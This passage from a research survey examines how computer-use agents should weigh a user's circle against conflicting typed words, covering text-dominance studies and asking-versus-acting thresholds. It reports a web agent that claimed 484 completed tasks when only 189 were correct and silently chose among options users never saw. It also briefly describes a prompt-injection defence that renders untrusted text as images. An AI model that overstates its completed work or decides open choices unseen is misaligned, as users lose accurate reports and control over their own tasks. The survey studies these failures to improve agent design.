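Lu and colleagues assume that the robot's reconstructed scene contains the target. In Chai, Prasov and Hong's study, about 5% of failures arose because the system listed only objects that the user had gestured at or recently discussed, or that the map had highlighted. If someone simply named another house on the map, it wasn't on the list, so the system couldn't choose it.

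Before dividing the products to get percentages, the agent should compare the best candidate's product with what a normal request would produce. With equal priors left out, a circle on row 14 and the word "March" give row 14 a product of 0.027, while a circle and a month that both fitted would give about 0.86. If the best product is far below normal, the agent should search hidden rows and other sheets before it trusts the percentages. It can also add a candidate for "something not listed", with a small prior, so that it becomes less confident in the listed candidates when they all fit poorly. That prior has to be based on records of how often the agent's lists have omitted what users wanted.

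## Which cue current models follow

An agent can weigh a user's circle against their words only if its underlying model uses both. Many vision-language models rely more on the words, a tendency known as text dominance. A text-dominant agent would follow the words even when the circle was the stronger evidence.

Several studies test similar conflicts, but none pairs a user's on-screen mark with a typed instruction that contradicts it. In most of them, the text is deliberately false, so a model that follows it is always wrong, whereas a user's words may well be right. The studies can therefore suggest which cue models tend to follow, but not how often an agent would choose the wrong target.

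### A contour around a lesion

The closest test uses photographs of the back of the eye. In *When Prompts Mislead*, Park and Park (2026) asked FundusExpert-1B, a small open ophthalmology model, to say whether each of 100 images showed haemorrhage (bleeding) or drusen (yellow deposits), answering with one of those two words. In some versions of the test, commercial software drew a contour around the lesion, and in some the prompt also stated, truly or falsely, that the findings suggested haemorrhage or drusen.

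| What the model received | Overall accuracy | Haemorrhages identified | Drusen identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image only | 58% | 34% | 82% |
| Image with contour | 75% | 56% | 94% |
| Contour and a true statement | 85% | 72% | 98% |
| Contour and a false statement | 46% | 26% | 66% |
| Contour, a false statement and step-by-step reasoning | 36% | 8% | 64% |

Adding the contour raised accuracy by 17 percentage points, and adding the false statement then lowered it by 29. Park and Park conclude that the text overrides the visual cue. This is slightly too strong, because the false statement always named the wrong condition, so a model that always followed it would have scored zero. Assuming this model used only the two permitted words, it gave the false answer 54% of the time, compared with 25% with the contour alone.

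The model did worse with step-by-step reasoning, identifying only 4 of the 50 haemorrhages when the prompt told it to describe the visible lesions first. Park and Park suggest that the model wrote descriptions to match the false statement. *PVFH-Bench* (2026) gives an example of how this can happen. A model first described an object as "a newspaper or a large magazine", then adopted the question's word "magazine" and answered as though a magazine were there.

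The model could see marks. In a separate check on images of 30 healthy eyes, it detected a blue marker and named its colour every time, and it placed the marker in the right part of the image 27 times. The check included no unmarked images, so the model might also have reported markers that weren't there.

This evidence comes from one model with about a billion parameters, and nobody compared the contours with an expert's. The conflict also differs from the one in the spreadsheet. The contour shows where the lesion is and the statement misdescribes it, as if a user had circled row 14 and wrongly said it was from March. The model never had to choose between the marked item and another that fitted the words.

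Marks can also conflict with pictures. *VIF-Bench* (Oshima, Yoshimura and colleagues, 2026) tested image generators on reference photographs combined with visual instructions, such as boxes for layout and arrows for the direction of light or wind. In 438 of the 1,241 tasks, a photograph had a strong look that might work against an instruction, such as neon lighting when an arrow indicated light from the front. Generators tended to follow the visual instructions less closely in these tasks, and the drop was most consistent for light and wind. But generators that understood visual instructions often did better with them than with the same constraints written in words, so text isn't always the stronger cue.

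### Typed and printed instructions

Zhang, Baroian and colleagues (2026), in *Render Before Reading*, gave six models two incompatible instructions, one typed and the other printed inside an image. There were 21 pairs of instructions, such as replying in French versus German, or writing a sentence about a cat versus a dog. The researchers varied which instruction was typed and which came first, and ran every combination five times, for 420 queries per model.

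Every model followed the typed instruction more often than the one printed in the image. Claude Haiku 4.5 was about twice as likely to follow the typed instruction, and Kimi-K2.6 about 300 times as likely. The models could read the images, since they almost always obeyed a printed instruction when it was the only one.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the gap to instruction tuning, the stage of training that teaches a model to follow instructions. Nearly all the instructions in that stage are text, and images mostly appear as things to describe or answer questions about. As evidence, they found that the gap was largely absent in models before instruction tuning and shrank after further training on harmless instructions printed in images.

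Zhang and colleagues use models' tendency to obey typed text more readily than text in images as a defence against prompt injection, by converting untrusted text into an image before the model reads it. The same tendency could make a model less likely to follow a user's circle if the agent's software passes it on only as pixels in a screenshot. Adding a typed line such as "the user circled row 14" would give the model that cue as text. Zhang and colleagues didn't test this, and a circle differs importantly from a sentence printed in an image because it only indicates what a command applies to, while the sentence is a complete command that competes with the user's.

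*Dissecting Dissonance* (Gao, Gan and colleagues, 2024) included conflicts between typed and printed instructions in its benchmark of 20,000 contradictory requests. Models of that time consistently struggled to recognise contradictions, but adding a sentence to warn them that the input might be inconsistent helped considerably.

*Do GUI Agents Know When Not to Act?* (2026) uses instructions that contradict what ordinary apps show on screen. One instruction asks the agent to click a red mail icon when the icon is blue, and another asks it to add the second product when the page shows only one. This is the right setting for a computer-use agent, but the user draws nothing, so the words conflict only with what is on the screen.

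### Descriptions that contradict a picture

Studies in which someone describes an attachment wrongly are less similar to the case of a mark. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Evidence, Different Judgments*, give the example of a user who asks for a meeting at 8 a.m. "based on the manager's recording", when the recording says 9 a.m. They tested three vision models and three speech models. In the prompt, they told each model to answer from the attachment, then gave it both the attachment and a false description of it.

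With the attachment alone, the models answered between 88% and 99% of questions correctly. When a false description followed the attachment, accuracy fell to between 6% and 70%. Putting the attachment after the description raised accuracy by 9.8 to 28.1 percentage points across all twelve combinations of model and dataset. On one set of photographs, Idefics3's accuracy rose from 66.9% to 95.0%, although the content of the prompt was the same.

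Telling the vision models to prioritise the image if it conflicted with the text didn't remove the effect of order, which stayed at 89% to 145% of its original size. Unrelated text produced only small, inconsistent order effects, so the effect depended mainly on the conflict.

An earlier study had found the opposite, that models relied more on text when the image came last. Li and colleagues traced this to that study's layout, which moved the task instructions along with the false description. They then tested one model on the same 807 examples with and without moving the instructions. Putting the image last lowered accuracy by 28.6 points when the instructions moved too, and raised it by 9.5 points when they stayed at the start.

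An agent's software decides whether the screenshot goes before or after the user's request, so an apparent preference for words may partly come from that order. Li and colleagues suggest swapping the order and querying the model again. If the answer changes, the system can flag the disagreement or check with the user before it does anything risky. The three vision models tested were small (3 to 12 billion parameters), and the conflict was over a fact about a photograph, such as the colour of a cup, with nobody indicating an item to act on.

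Lai and Huang (2026), in *Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?*, tested larger models on 499 pictures of odd scenes, each paired with a false sentence describing what one would normally expect to see. They compared three ways of presenting each pair. In the first, the model received the picture and sentence together. In the second, it also had to compare them step by step. In the third, it described the picture before seeing the sentence, then received both the description and the sentence in a second query.

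| Model | Picture and false sentence together | Step-by-step comparison | Picture described first |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 7.9% | 48.1% | 84.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.7% | 46.2% | 86.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 52.3% | 65.1% | 79.9% |
| Qwen3-Thinking | 41.7% | 55.1% | 80.0% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 49.3% | 39.5% | 58.8% |
| Qwen3-Instruct | 77.8% | 55.5% | 68.0% |

Step-by-step reasoning helped three of the models and hurt the other three, so the decline Park and Park measured is not a general rule. Describing the picture first helped every model except Qwen3-Instruct. GPT-5.1's description scored only 49.7% when Lai and Huang tested it by itself, and the rest of the gain came from the second query.

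GPT-5.1's score of 7.9% also depends heavily on the wording of the false sentences. Gemini 3 Flash wrote the original sentences. When GPT-4o wrote new ones for 100 of the pictures, GPT-5.1 scored 68.0% on those under the same procedure. A single percentage is therefore weak evidence of how text-dominant a model is in general.

The pictures were hard even without misleading text: GPT-5.1 got only 26.3% right. The false sentences agreed with common sense, which made them easier to believe. Common sense doesn't favor either month in the spreadsheet, where an April hotel invoice is as ordinary as a March one. Still, an agent could use the two-stage procedure by asking the model what the user circled before showing it the typed request. This hasn't been tested with marks.

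### Words inside the picture

Text can also mislead a model when it is part of the scene. In *SIGNPOST-BENCH*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 20 models to work out where 5,111 photographs were taken. They also edited each photograph to make four more versions. One had selected text removed, such as the wording on a street sign or shopfront. The others replaced it with text that suited the location, unrelated text, or text that suggested a different place.

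The median error rose from 282 kilometres on the original photographs to 1,347 kilometres on those with conflicting text. Part of the increase was general confusion, since even unrelated words added 959 kilometres to the average error compared with the versions that had the text removed. Conflicting words added 1,577 kilometres by the same comparison, and they also pulled answers towards a false location. Where the researchers could identify that location, between 6.5% and 20.1% of answers landed within 50 kilometres of it, depending on the model.

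Real signs usually helped, since models located the original photographs better than the versions without text. Relying on signs is therefore sensible unless someone has changed them. The test shows that words can strongly influence a model without being typed into the prompt. However, both cues were inside the image and neither came from a user, so the test can't show whether a circle would outweigh a typed request.

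### How much weight each cue gets

Most of these studies record only which cue the model follows. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, measured how much weight models gave each cue and compared it with the ideal weight. Six models had to estimate the position of a marker on a ruled line. The image showed the marker with varying amounts of blur and noise, and a sentence gave its position as a range of varying width. On some trials, the image and the sentence disagreed slightly.

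All six models gave the image more weight when it was the more reliable cue, but most adjusted much less than the Bayesian calculation requires. Their average weight on the image ranged from 0.01 to 0.49, while an ideal observer's would have ranged from 0.15 to 0.54.

Those averages can be misleading, because between 39% and 78% of answers were exactly the midpoint of the range in the sentence. A model with an average weight of 0.3 on the image may have used only the text on most trials and only the image on the rest. Over many requests, an agent that behaved this way might appear to balance pointing and words sensibly, even though it ignored one of them each time.

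*Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) also found that models rely on text more when the image is harder to read. If a prompt gave the wrong number of objects, models corrected it when there were few objects in the image but stopped doing so as the number grew.

In another of Xie and Alanwar's experiments, models mostly followed the image. The researchers recoloured objects in photographs, for example turning a banana purple, and asked models what colour the objects were. The models gave the colour shown 64% to 79% of the time. Using the word "banana" in the question, instead of "object", lowered the probability of that answer by only 4 to 9 percentage points. A noun that only suggests yellow is a much weaker cue than a sentence stating the wrong answer, so how strongly models favour text over an image depends on what the text asserts.

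### What happens inside the model

A model that follows the text might not have seen the image properly, or it might have seen the image and not used it. Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?*, examined these possibilities in four models with about 7 billion parameters. They paired pictures with false captions, such as a dog captioned "A photo of a cat", and asked either what was in the image or what the caption said.

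Models commonly favour text over images, but not always. InstructBLIP and LLaVA-OneVision often described the image when asked about the caption. Qwen2.5-VL leaned towards the caption on two sets of small pictures and was fairly balanced on the other sets.

Hua and colleagues then trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the models' internal states. After the early layers, the probes could recover the content of both the image and the caption. By the final layers, they could also classify almost perfectly whether the two agreed. So the models' internal states represented both inputs and the conflict between them, even when the models gave the wrong answer.

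To find out whether the image or the caption dominated a model's internal representation, the researchers sorted its internal states into clusters and checked whether examples grouped by shared picture or by shared caption. The degree to which the requested input dominated had a correlation of 0.94 with accuracy across models and tasks.

The researchers also looked for the parts of Qwen2.5-VL that control whether it favours the image or the caption. They multiplied the output of individual attention heads, components that move information from one part of the input to another, by factors between −10 and 10 to see how the answers changed. Some, called "promotion heads", always favoured the same input, either the image or the caption, while "router heads" favoured whichever input the question was about. Amplifying one router head tenfold improved answers about both images and captions on nearly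 all the datasets.

Router heads may not help much in the spreadsheet case. Hua and colleagues specified in their questions which source to report, but a user who circles row 14 and types "March" doesn't specify which cue to trust. The study's captions also labeled whole pictures, and its tests involved no marks or actions.

*Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) found that several models clearly encoded the visual information even when their answers followed expectations learned from language. This supports the view that models take in the image and then fail to use it.

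A model can register a conflict without mentioning it. *Uncertainty, Not Concealment* (2026) found that models given chest X-rays with mismatched text paid less attention to the image, deferred to the text and never mentioned the contradiction. It argues that the models were uncertain rather than hiding a correct answer, so pressing them to reveal one wouldn't help. Its evidence about the models' internal workings comes mainly from one model and is largely correlational.

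The words can also change how a model represents the picture. *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) compared a model's internal representation of an object when the question referred to it and when it didn't. Adding the difference to another object's representation, and subtracting it from the original's, could switch the model's answer to the other object. If the same happens with screenshots, typing "the March hotel invoice" may make row 13 stand out in the model's representation before the model uses the circle.

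### Robots that neglect the instruction

Models that control robots often have the opposite fault and let what they see override the instruction. In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) placed simulated robots in familiar scenes and asked them to do a different task from the one they had practised there. One model, OpenVLA-OFT, touched the object named in the instruction in 4.7% of trials and the object from the practised task in 83.6%. For another, π0.5, the figures were 30.8% and 65.6%.

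The robots had learned to recognise the task from the scene. OpenVLA-OFT completed 69.1% of the standard tasks with no instruction. In one group of scenes, three models touched the correct object 39.0% of the time on average, which rose to 64.4% when the object they had practised with was removed.

Xie and Alanwar showed that whether a model follows instructions depends heavily on its training. They gave OpenVLA-OFT instructions that belonged to another task in the same scene. When the model had trained on ten tasks in one scene, it carried out these instructions 97% of the time, because only the instruction had distinguished those tasks in training. When each task had its own arrangement of objects, it did so at most 1% of the time. In those scenes, π0.5 completed the instructed task in 28% of trials, the task it had trained on there in 30%, and neither in 42%.

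Internal measurements fit this explanation. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) identified the type of instruction from robot models' internal states with more than 99% accuracy, even though the models' behaviour often hardly changed when the instruction did. The models relied on the instruction mainly when the scene left the goal unclear. *LA4VLA* (2026) likewise found that a robot model that seemed to follow instructions no longer did so reliably when the researchers substituted an image associated with the opposite movement.

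This doesn't mean that a robot would favour a user's pointing over their words, because the visual cue that the models followed was a familiar scene, not a signal from the user. Robots may also make little use of pointing. Yanagida and colleagues measured how much a robot's success depended on boxes drawn around the objects that the user had indicated. When they trained the model on all types of instruction at once, the boxes raised its success on spoken-style commands by 22 percentage points in familiar layouts, but by only 0.9 points after they rearranged the objects. When they trained it on language first and added the boxes later, the boxes raised success in the rearranged layouts by 29.2 points.

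Xie and Alanwar also tried to teach a robot to use a visual mark. They painted a coloured square in the corner of every training image, with a different colour for each of ten tasks, so the square alone identified the task. The robot barely learned to use the square. When the square and the instruction disagreed, the robot followed the instruction 92% of the time, compared with 93% for a robot trained without squares. When the instruction was unreadable, it completed the task shown by the square only 7% to 8% of the time.

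Xie and Alanwar's explanation is that the model could already do the tasks from the instructions, so training put little pressure on it to learn a second cue. The square was a code for a whole task and didn't point at anything, so a circle might be easier to learn. But a computer-use agent trained only on examples where the typed request already identifies the target may learn to ignore circles for the same reason.

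## Choosing whether to act, preview or ask

The user who circled row 14 (April) and typed "delete the March hotel invoice" more likely meant row 13, with a probability of 0.585 by the earlier estimate. An agent that deleted row 13 would therefore be wrong about four times in ten. Whether it should take that risk depends on how much harm a wrong deletion would do and how much a question would bother the user.

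### Expected utility

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) sets out a general rule for this choice and illustrates it with LookOut, an assistant for Microsoft's email and calendar program. LookOut read each email the user opened and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. It then did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment.

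The rule compares expected utilities. A utility is a number for how good an outcome is for the user, and an expected utility averages those numbers over the possible outcomes, weighted by probability. If p is the probability that the user has the goal G, then

EU(act) = p × u(act, G) + (1 − p) × u(act, not G)

EU(wait) = p × u(wait, G) + (1 − p) × u(wait, not G)

Both are straight lines when plotted against p, and they cross at a threshold, p*. The assistant should act only when p is above it. Setting the two equal gives p* = H / (H + B), where H is the harm of an unwanted action compared with waiting, and B is the benefit of a wanted one. If an unwanted action does nine times as much harm as a wanted one does good, the assistant should be at least 90% sure before it acts.

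Asking the user adds a third line. Asking is usually better than acting wrongly and worse than acting rightly, so there are two thresholds, a lower one between waiting and asking and an upper one between asking and acting. Both depend on the situation. Horvitz notes that an unwanted action bothers people more when they are absorbed in something else, which raises the threshold. He also notes that a rushed user loses more from inaction, which lowers it. LookOut's users could set the utilities or the thresholds themselves.

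A user who types "delete" has already asked for something, so the agent can rule out waiting and only has to compare acting, previewing and asking.

### The choice in seconds

Acting, previewing and asking can be compared by how much of the user's time each takes. Let q be the chance that the agent's best guess is wrong, C the time lost to a wrong action and Q the time taken by a question. Acting loses q × C on average, so it beats asking when q × C is less than Q. A preview takes a short time, v, and catches some share k of the errors, so the average time lost is v + (1 − k) × q × C.

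The figures below are illustrative. A question takes 8 seconds. A preview takes 2 seconds and catches 90% of errors. A wrong edit sets the user back 15 seconds if it can be undone, and a wrong permanent deletion sets them back 600. As in the earlier examples, the chance of error is 0.415 for adjacent rows that differ only in the month and 0.012 for a detailed description that fits only one row.

| Type of action | Chance of error | Act | Preview | Ask |
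|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit that can be undone | 0.415 | 6.2 | 2.6 | 8 |
| Permanent deletion | 0.415 | 249 | 26.9 | 8 |
| Edit that can be undone | 0.012 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 8 |
| Permanent deletion | 0.012 | 7.2 | 2.7 | 8 |

On these figures, the agent should act when q × C is below about 2.2 seconds, ask when it is above 60 seconds, and show a preview in between. For an edit that can be undone, the agent should act if the chance of error is below about 15% and preview otherwise. An 8-second question is never justified for such an edit, because even a certain mistake loses only 15 seconds, which is below the 60-second threshold. For a permanent deletion, the agent should act only if the chance of error is below about 0.4%, preview between 0.4% and 10%, and ask above 10%.

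Most spreadsheets let the user restore a deleted row, so the agent should respond to the circle on row 14 with a preview. But the 15 seconds for a mistake applies only if the user notices it. If the user missed one wrong deletion in ten and lost 600 seconds to it later, the average time lost per mistake would rise to 73.5 seconds. Acting would then take an average of 30.5 seconds of the user's time, a preview 5.1 and asking 8. The preview would still be best, but asking would now be better than acting.

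The preview's advantage depends on the user watching. At an error chance of 0.415, previewing an undoable edit is better than acting without a preview only if the user catches at least about a third of the mistakes. If a highlight appears for three seconds while the user is in another window, the user may catch none. The calculation leaves out the time spent correcting mistakes caught in the preview. Adding 8 seconds for each correction raises the expected time lost with a preview from 2.6 seconds to 5.6, which is still less than the time lost without one.

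Making an action reversible can help far more than improving the estimate. If the agent moves the invoice to a holding sheet instead of permanently deleting it, the time lost by acting on the same uncertain guess falls from 249 seconds to 6.2. Horvitz similarly recommends that a system unsure of the user's goal do less, but do it correctly. When LookOut couldn't identify which day an email referred to, it opened the calendar at the right week and let the user choose the day.

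### Setting the threshold from data

The cost rule needs a reliable value for q, and a language model's confidence scores may not provide one. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) avoids this problem by using conformal prediction, a statistical method that sets a threshold from past cases with known answers. Its system, KnowNo, decides when a robot should ask a person which of several plans to carry out.

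Applied to the spreadsheet agent, the method would go as follows.

1. The developer collects requests with known targets, say 400 of them, and chooses a success rate, say 85%.
2. For each request, the developer takes the probability that the model gave to the right target and subtracts it from 1. A high score means that the model thought the right answer unlikely.
3. The developer sorts the scores from lowest to highest and takes the 341st, which is 85% of 401, rounded up. Suppose that score is 0.7.
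4. For a new request, the agent keeps every candidate with a probability of at least 1 − 0.7 = 0.3. If one candidate is left, the agent acts on it. Otherwise it asks.

With probabilities of 0.585 and 0.415, both rows stay on the list, so the agent asks. With the detailed description, row 14 has a probability of 0.012 and drops off the list, so the agent deletes row 13.

The method works because a new request from the same source is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking, so the right target falls below the threshold at most 15% of the time. This holds even if the model's probabilities are poor. In one of Ren and colleagues' tests, the older model GPT-3.5 favoured certain answer letters regardless of the answers' content. The robot still met the success target with GPT-3.5, but it had to ask for help in 86% of scenarios, compared with 67% with a less biased model.

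Ren and colleagues also ran 50 trials in which a robot arm sorted toy food according to a person's preferences, only some of which it knew. The target was 75% success. With KnowNo, the robot succeeded in 74% of trials and asked at least one question in 92%. With no help, it succeeded in 38%. With a simpler method that added up the model's raw probabilities, it asked for help in every trial and succeeded in 72%.

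The guarantee holds on average across requests like those in the calibration set. If only one request in a hundred contains a real conflict, an agent could choose the wrong target in every conflict and still succeed 99% of the time. A developer who wants a guarantee for conflicts has to calibrate on requests that contain them. The guarantee also counts all errors equally, so permanent deletions would need a separate, stricter error limit.

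Ren and colleagues assume that the text given to the model correctly lists the objects in the scene, and that the person answers questions correctly. A spreadsheet agent can meet the first assumption more easily than a robot can. The second fails when the user wrongly believes that row 14 is the March invoice and the question doesn't reveal the mistake.

### Comparing the four policies

The table applies the same costs to the four policies introduced at the start: follow the words, follow the pointing, always ask, or weigh the words against the pointing. It averages over the three earlier examples (adjacent rows, rows ten apart, and a detailed description), which are assumed to be equally common.

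| Policy | Edit that can be undone | Permanent deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the words | 7.0 seconds | 279 seconds |
| Follow the pointing | 8.0 seconds | 321 seconds |
| Always ask | 8.0 seconds | 8.0 seconds |
| Weigh the two, then act, preview or ask | 1.1 seconds | 4.9 seconds |

Following the words has advantages that these averages don't show. It is predictable, and a user who dislikes the result can reread the sentence to see why the agent acted as it did. Clear descriptions were also reliable in the tube-assembly study. But users can easily type a wrong word, and someone who misreads the table will describe the wrong row confidently and in full. A user who drew a circle also presumably wanted the agent to consider it.

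One argument for letting pointing decide is that ordinary software has worked this way for forty years. When someone selects a file and presses the delete key, the computer deletes that file, even if the user had another name in mind, and users accept this. The user was also looking at the screen while drawing the circle, and may have typed the month from memory. However, ordinary software highlights exactly one item before acting on it, so the user always gets a preview. A hand-drawn loop provides no such check, and it can easily land one row too high or low.

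Asking about every conflict may add little time on average, because real conflicts may be rare. If each question took 8 seconds and one request in 200 contained a conflict, the questions would add an average of 0.04 seconds per request. The actual delay would be longer, because the agent would also ask about disagreements that are only apparent, such as a circle that marks a destination. People who receive many needless questions may also start to answer without reading them. And if the user is away, an agent that always asks can't finish any request in which it finds a disagreement.

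Weighing the cues scores best in the table partly because the calculation assumes that the probabilities are right. A small error in them can change which row looks more likely, but it matters less for the choice between acting, previewing and asking. If the chance of error is anywhere between 15% and 50%, the agent should preview an edit that can be undone and ask before a permanent one, so even a large mistake in its estimate within that range doesn't change what it should do.

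A bigger risk is that the agent is overconfident. For permanent deletions, weighing the cues saves only about 3 seconds over always asking, and a few wrong deletions would cancel that benefit. A developer who has no data on real conflicts should therefore make the agent ask before every permanent action on a disputed target, and let it weigh the cues only for actions that the user can undo, where weighing saves more time and mistakes do less harm.

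### What AI companies tell their models

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI revised the Model Spec, its published rules for its models' behaviour. The announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, explains that models have to understand people's intentions to handle situations that their instructions don't cover. The new version has five underlying values, and Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) quotes the company as calling the first, faithfulness to human intent, the foundation of its approach.

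OpenAI limits how far a model should act on its own guess about a user's intent. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage in which the company warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". According to Mowshowitz's summary, a model should follow both the letter and the spirit of an instruction, seek clarification as needed, and check with users who might not endorse their request on reflection.

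When a request is ambiguous, the model should cover all the possibilities where it can, for example by answering both readings of a question. An agent can't do this with a deletion. If it is unclear whether the user meant row 13 or row 14, deleting both is a mistake unless the user wanted both gone.

Under the Spec's new section on context, models should use what they know about the user and the conversation, but not let it override the details of a request. This limits the prior in the earlier formula. If the user has been cancelling an April trip, that history makes row 14 more likely to be the intended row, but it doesn't justify treating "March" as a typing error and deleting row 14 without mentioning it. The agent could highlight row 14 and point out the mismatch, which would take into account both the history and the word "March".

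An earlier version of OpenAI's guidance (OpenAI, 2025) told models to work out which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent, and to ask clarifying questions "as appropriate". It listed misaligned goals and execution errors as separate risks. Mowshowitz reports that the newer version groups them together, and would have kept them separate. Wrong-target actions are a good reason to separate them, because an agent that deletes the wrong row may have executed every click correctly. In that case, asking the user might prevent the mistake, but more accurate clicking would not.

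The revision also moved the rule about controlling and communicating side effects to a lower level, where users can explicitly override it, so a user could tell the agent to stop reporting its changes. In the expenses spreadsheet, that would remove one of the few ways to discover a wrong deletion.

Mowshowitz contrasts the Spec's rules of action with Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, which emphasises character and virtue. A developer can check whether an agent asked for clarification when a rule required it, but under guidance about character, the developer has to judge whether a conscientious assistant would have asked. Such guidance is harder to test, though it copes better with cases that nobody foresaw, such as a user circling one thing and describing another. Anthropic's guide for developers, *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*, gives advice on approvals, on agents that stop before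 the work is done, and on "caution that builds up", so developers evidently have to deal with too much stopping as well as too little.

### Agents that pause

Two research systems show how hard it is to judge what is appropriate. For *Morae*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2025) first had four blind or low-vision people use a web agent for a week. The agent reported completing 484 tasks but had completed only 189 of them correctly. In 182 of the others, the user's request left a choice open and the agent made it without asking. For example, it chose one of several sparkling waters that shared the lowest price. Follow-up interviews showed that in 95% of such cases, participants had not known about the other options.

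Peng and colleagues then built Morae, an agent that checks at every step for choices the user has left open. It writes questions about what might be ambiguous and answers them from the request, the screen and its past actions. If it finds a real ambiguity, it gathers the details the user needs to decide, then pauses and presents the options. The researchers tested Morae on 256 tasks, half of which needed a pause.

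| Agent | Share of its pauses that were correct | Share of needed pauses it made | Success when no pause was needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed to pause when preferences are unclear | 60.0% | 18.6% | 33.1% |
| OpenAI's Operator | 58.7% | 59.1% | 55.5% |
| Morae | 59.7% | 69.8% | 44.8% |

Adding an instruction to the prompt may not be enough to solve the problem. The agent in the first row had the instruction and three examples, but still missed four out of five of the pauses it should have made. Morae missed the fewest, but about two in five of its pauses were wrong, and it did worse than Operator on tasks that needed no pause. All these agents used models from 2025 or earlier, so the absolute figures are probably out of date.

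Ten other blind or low-vision people tried Morae, Operator and the original web agent, and all ten preferred Morae. With Morae, they made an average of 4.0 choices that matched their preferences, compared with 3.0 with Operator and 1.9 with the original agent. They also took longer with Morae, at 129 seconds compared with 87 and 56. Some tasks involved more than one question, and screen readers present options one after another, but the extra time suggests that 8 seconds may be too low an estimate for a question. If a question took 27 seconds or more, the cost rule would favour a preview even for the permanent deletion at an error chance of 0.415, provided that the preview still took 2 seconds and caught 90% of errors. Developers should measure how long questions and previews take for the people who will use the agent.

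Participants differed in how often they wanted to be interrupted. One was happy to let the agent proceed alone but thought others would want more pauses. This participant suggested a setting to control how often the agent pauses, much like LookOut's adjustable thresholds. Peng and colleagues propose replacing Morae's yes-or-no decision about pausing with a score for each step and a threshold that depends on the user and the action, so that a payment would trigger a pause more readily than scrolling.

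*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025), from Microsoft Research, instead bases the need for approval on whether an action can be undone. Developers label each type of action as always, maybe or never irreversible. The agent asks for approval before uploading a file, which is always irreversible, but scrolls without asking. A click may be irreversible, so a separate language model judges whether it needs the user's approval.

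This guard would do little for the circled invoice, because it checks whether the user should approve an action, not whether the agent has the right target. The judge might well allow a deletion that the user could undo. Magentic-UI also asks clarifying questions before it starts if the request seems unclear. Once it is working, it is instructed to turn to the user only after its other attempts have failed. An agent that has misjudged the target wouldn't meet that condition, because deleting row 13 would succeed.

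Occasional help can still greatly improve an agent's completion rate. On 162 general research tasks, Magentic-UI completed 30.3% alone and 51.9% with a simulated user who had extra information about each task. It asked that user for help in only 10% of tasks. Part of the gain came from the 18% of tasks in which the simulated user answered in the agent's place.

Twelve people also used the system for an hour each. Six thought it unnecessary to approve adding an item to a shopping cart, but participants endorsed approvals for payments, emails and subscriptions. Three found it excessive to approve a new plan they had just asked for, while five wanted more clarifying questions when a task was underspecified. People seem to dislike confirming what they have already said but welcome questions about what they haven't. When a user's circle and sentence conflict, the user hasn't said which one the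 agent should follow, so they would probably welcome a question.

### Wording the question

When asking a good question, the agent shows the user both items and says how they differ. For the expenses spreadsheet, the agent could highlight both rows and write: "You circled the April hotel invoice (row 14) but asked me to delete the March one (row 13). Should I delete March, April or neither?"

"Delete the March hotel invoice?" is shorter but worse. A user who believes that row 14 is the March invoice will say yes, and the agent will delete row 13. "Are you sure?" is worse still, since the user has no reason to be unsure. In both cases, the agent asks the user to confirm its reading without mentioning the conflict.

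The third option, "neither", is for the user who circled row 14 thinking it was a duplicate and now sees that it is April's bill. KnowNo likewise adds "an option not listed here" to every set of plans, and four of Magentic-UI's twelve participants asked for a third choice beyond approving or rejecting an action. The agent should also not preselect an answer, because a user in a hurry will accept whatever is already selected.

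A preview needs to give the same information in less space. Highlighting row 13 in red and counting down from five shows which row the agent will delete, but a user who isn't thinking about months may notice only that it's a hotel invoice. Adding "March, not the circled April invoice" makes the mismatch visible. Bolt's terminal in 1980 gave a simpler preview by fading the colour of the chosen shape, which was enough when the shapes looked nothing alike.

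### When to ask

Mozannar and colleagues argue for settling ambiguities before work starts, because an agent may then run for minutes or hours, and correcting a misunderstanding afterwards takes far more effort. Morae's results seem to conflict with this. A version that wrote all its questions at the first step was right in only 30.2% of its pauses, about half Morae's rate, partly because it paused before it had identified the options.

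When the agent should ask depends on when it has the facts. For example, it can't ask the user to choose between equally cheap drinks until it has searched the shop. But when what the user circled conflicts with what they said, the agent has both from the start, while the user is still at the screen and remembers what they meant. The agent should ask then, unless it has to look further to find out whether the conflict is real.

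If the agent discovers the conflict later, it can safely wait to ask until just before the first step that depends on the answer and can't be undone. Suppose the user wants the agent to delete the invoice, add up the remaining expenses and submit the claim. The agent can undo the deletion but not the submission. If it previewed the deletion and got no response, it should still ask before submitting, because deleting the wrong invoice would make the claim's total wrong. Two of Magentic-UI's participants preferred to get several questions in one interruption, so the agent could raise any other doubts about the claim at the same time.

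### When the user is away

Many people will delegate a task so they can do something else. *Let Gemini tackle repetitive chores on your Mac* (Friedman, 2026) presents computer use in Google's Gemini app as a way to hand over repetitive chores. The app's live preview lets an attentive user catch a mistake, but it protects less than a pause, because the agent may already have deleted a row by the time the user looks back.

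Several people in the Magentic-UI study also wanted to run tasks in the background. One said that having to watch the agent the whole time "defeats the whole purpose". Some found it hard to resume a task after looking away, and two suggested a summary of each task's status. When an agent leaves a question for the user to answer later, it should therefore repeat the original request and show the circle, since the user may have forgotten both.

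If nobody answers, the agent's next step should depend on whether the action can be undone. LookOut waited longer for a reply when it estimated a higher probability that the user wanted help, and if none came, it withdrew without acting. For a permanent deletion, the computer-use agent should do the same and leave the invoice alone, because a user in another room hasn't consented by staying silent. For an edit that can be undone, the agent may go ahead with its best guess when the countdown ends, as long as it tells the user later.

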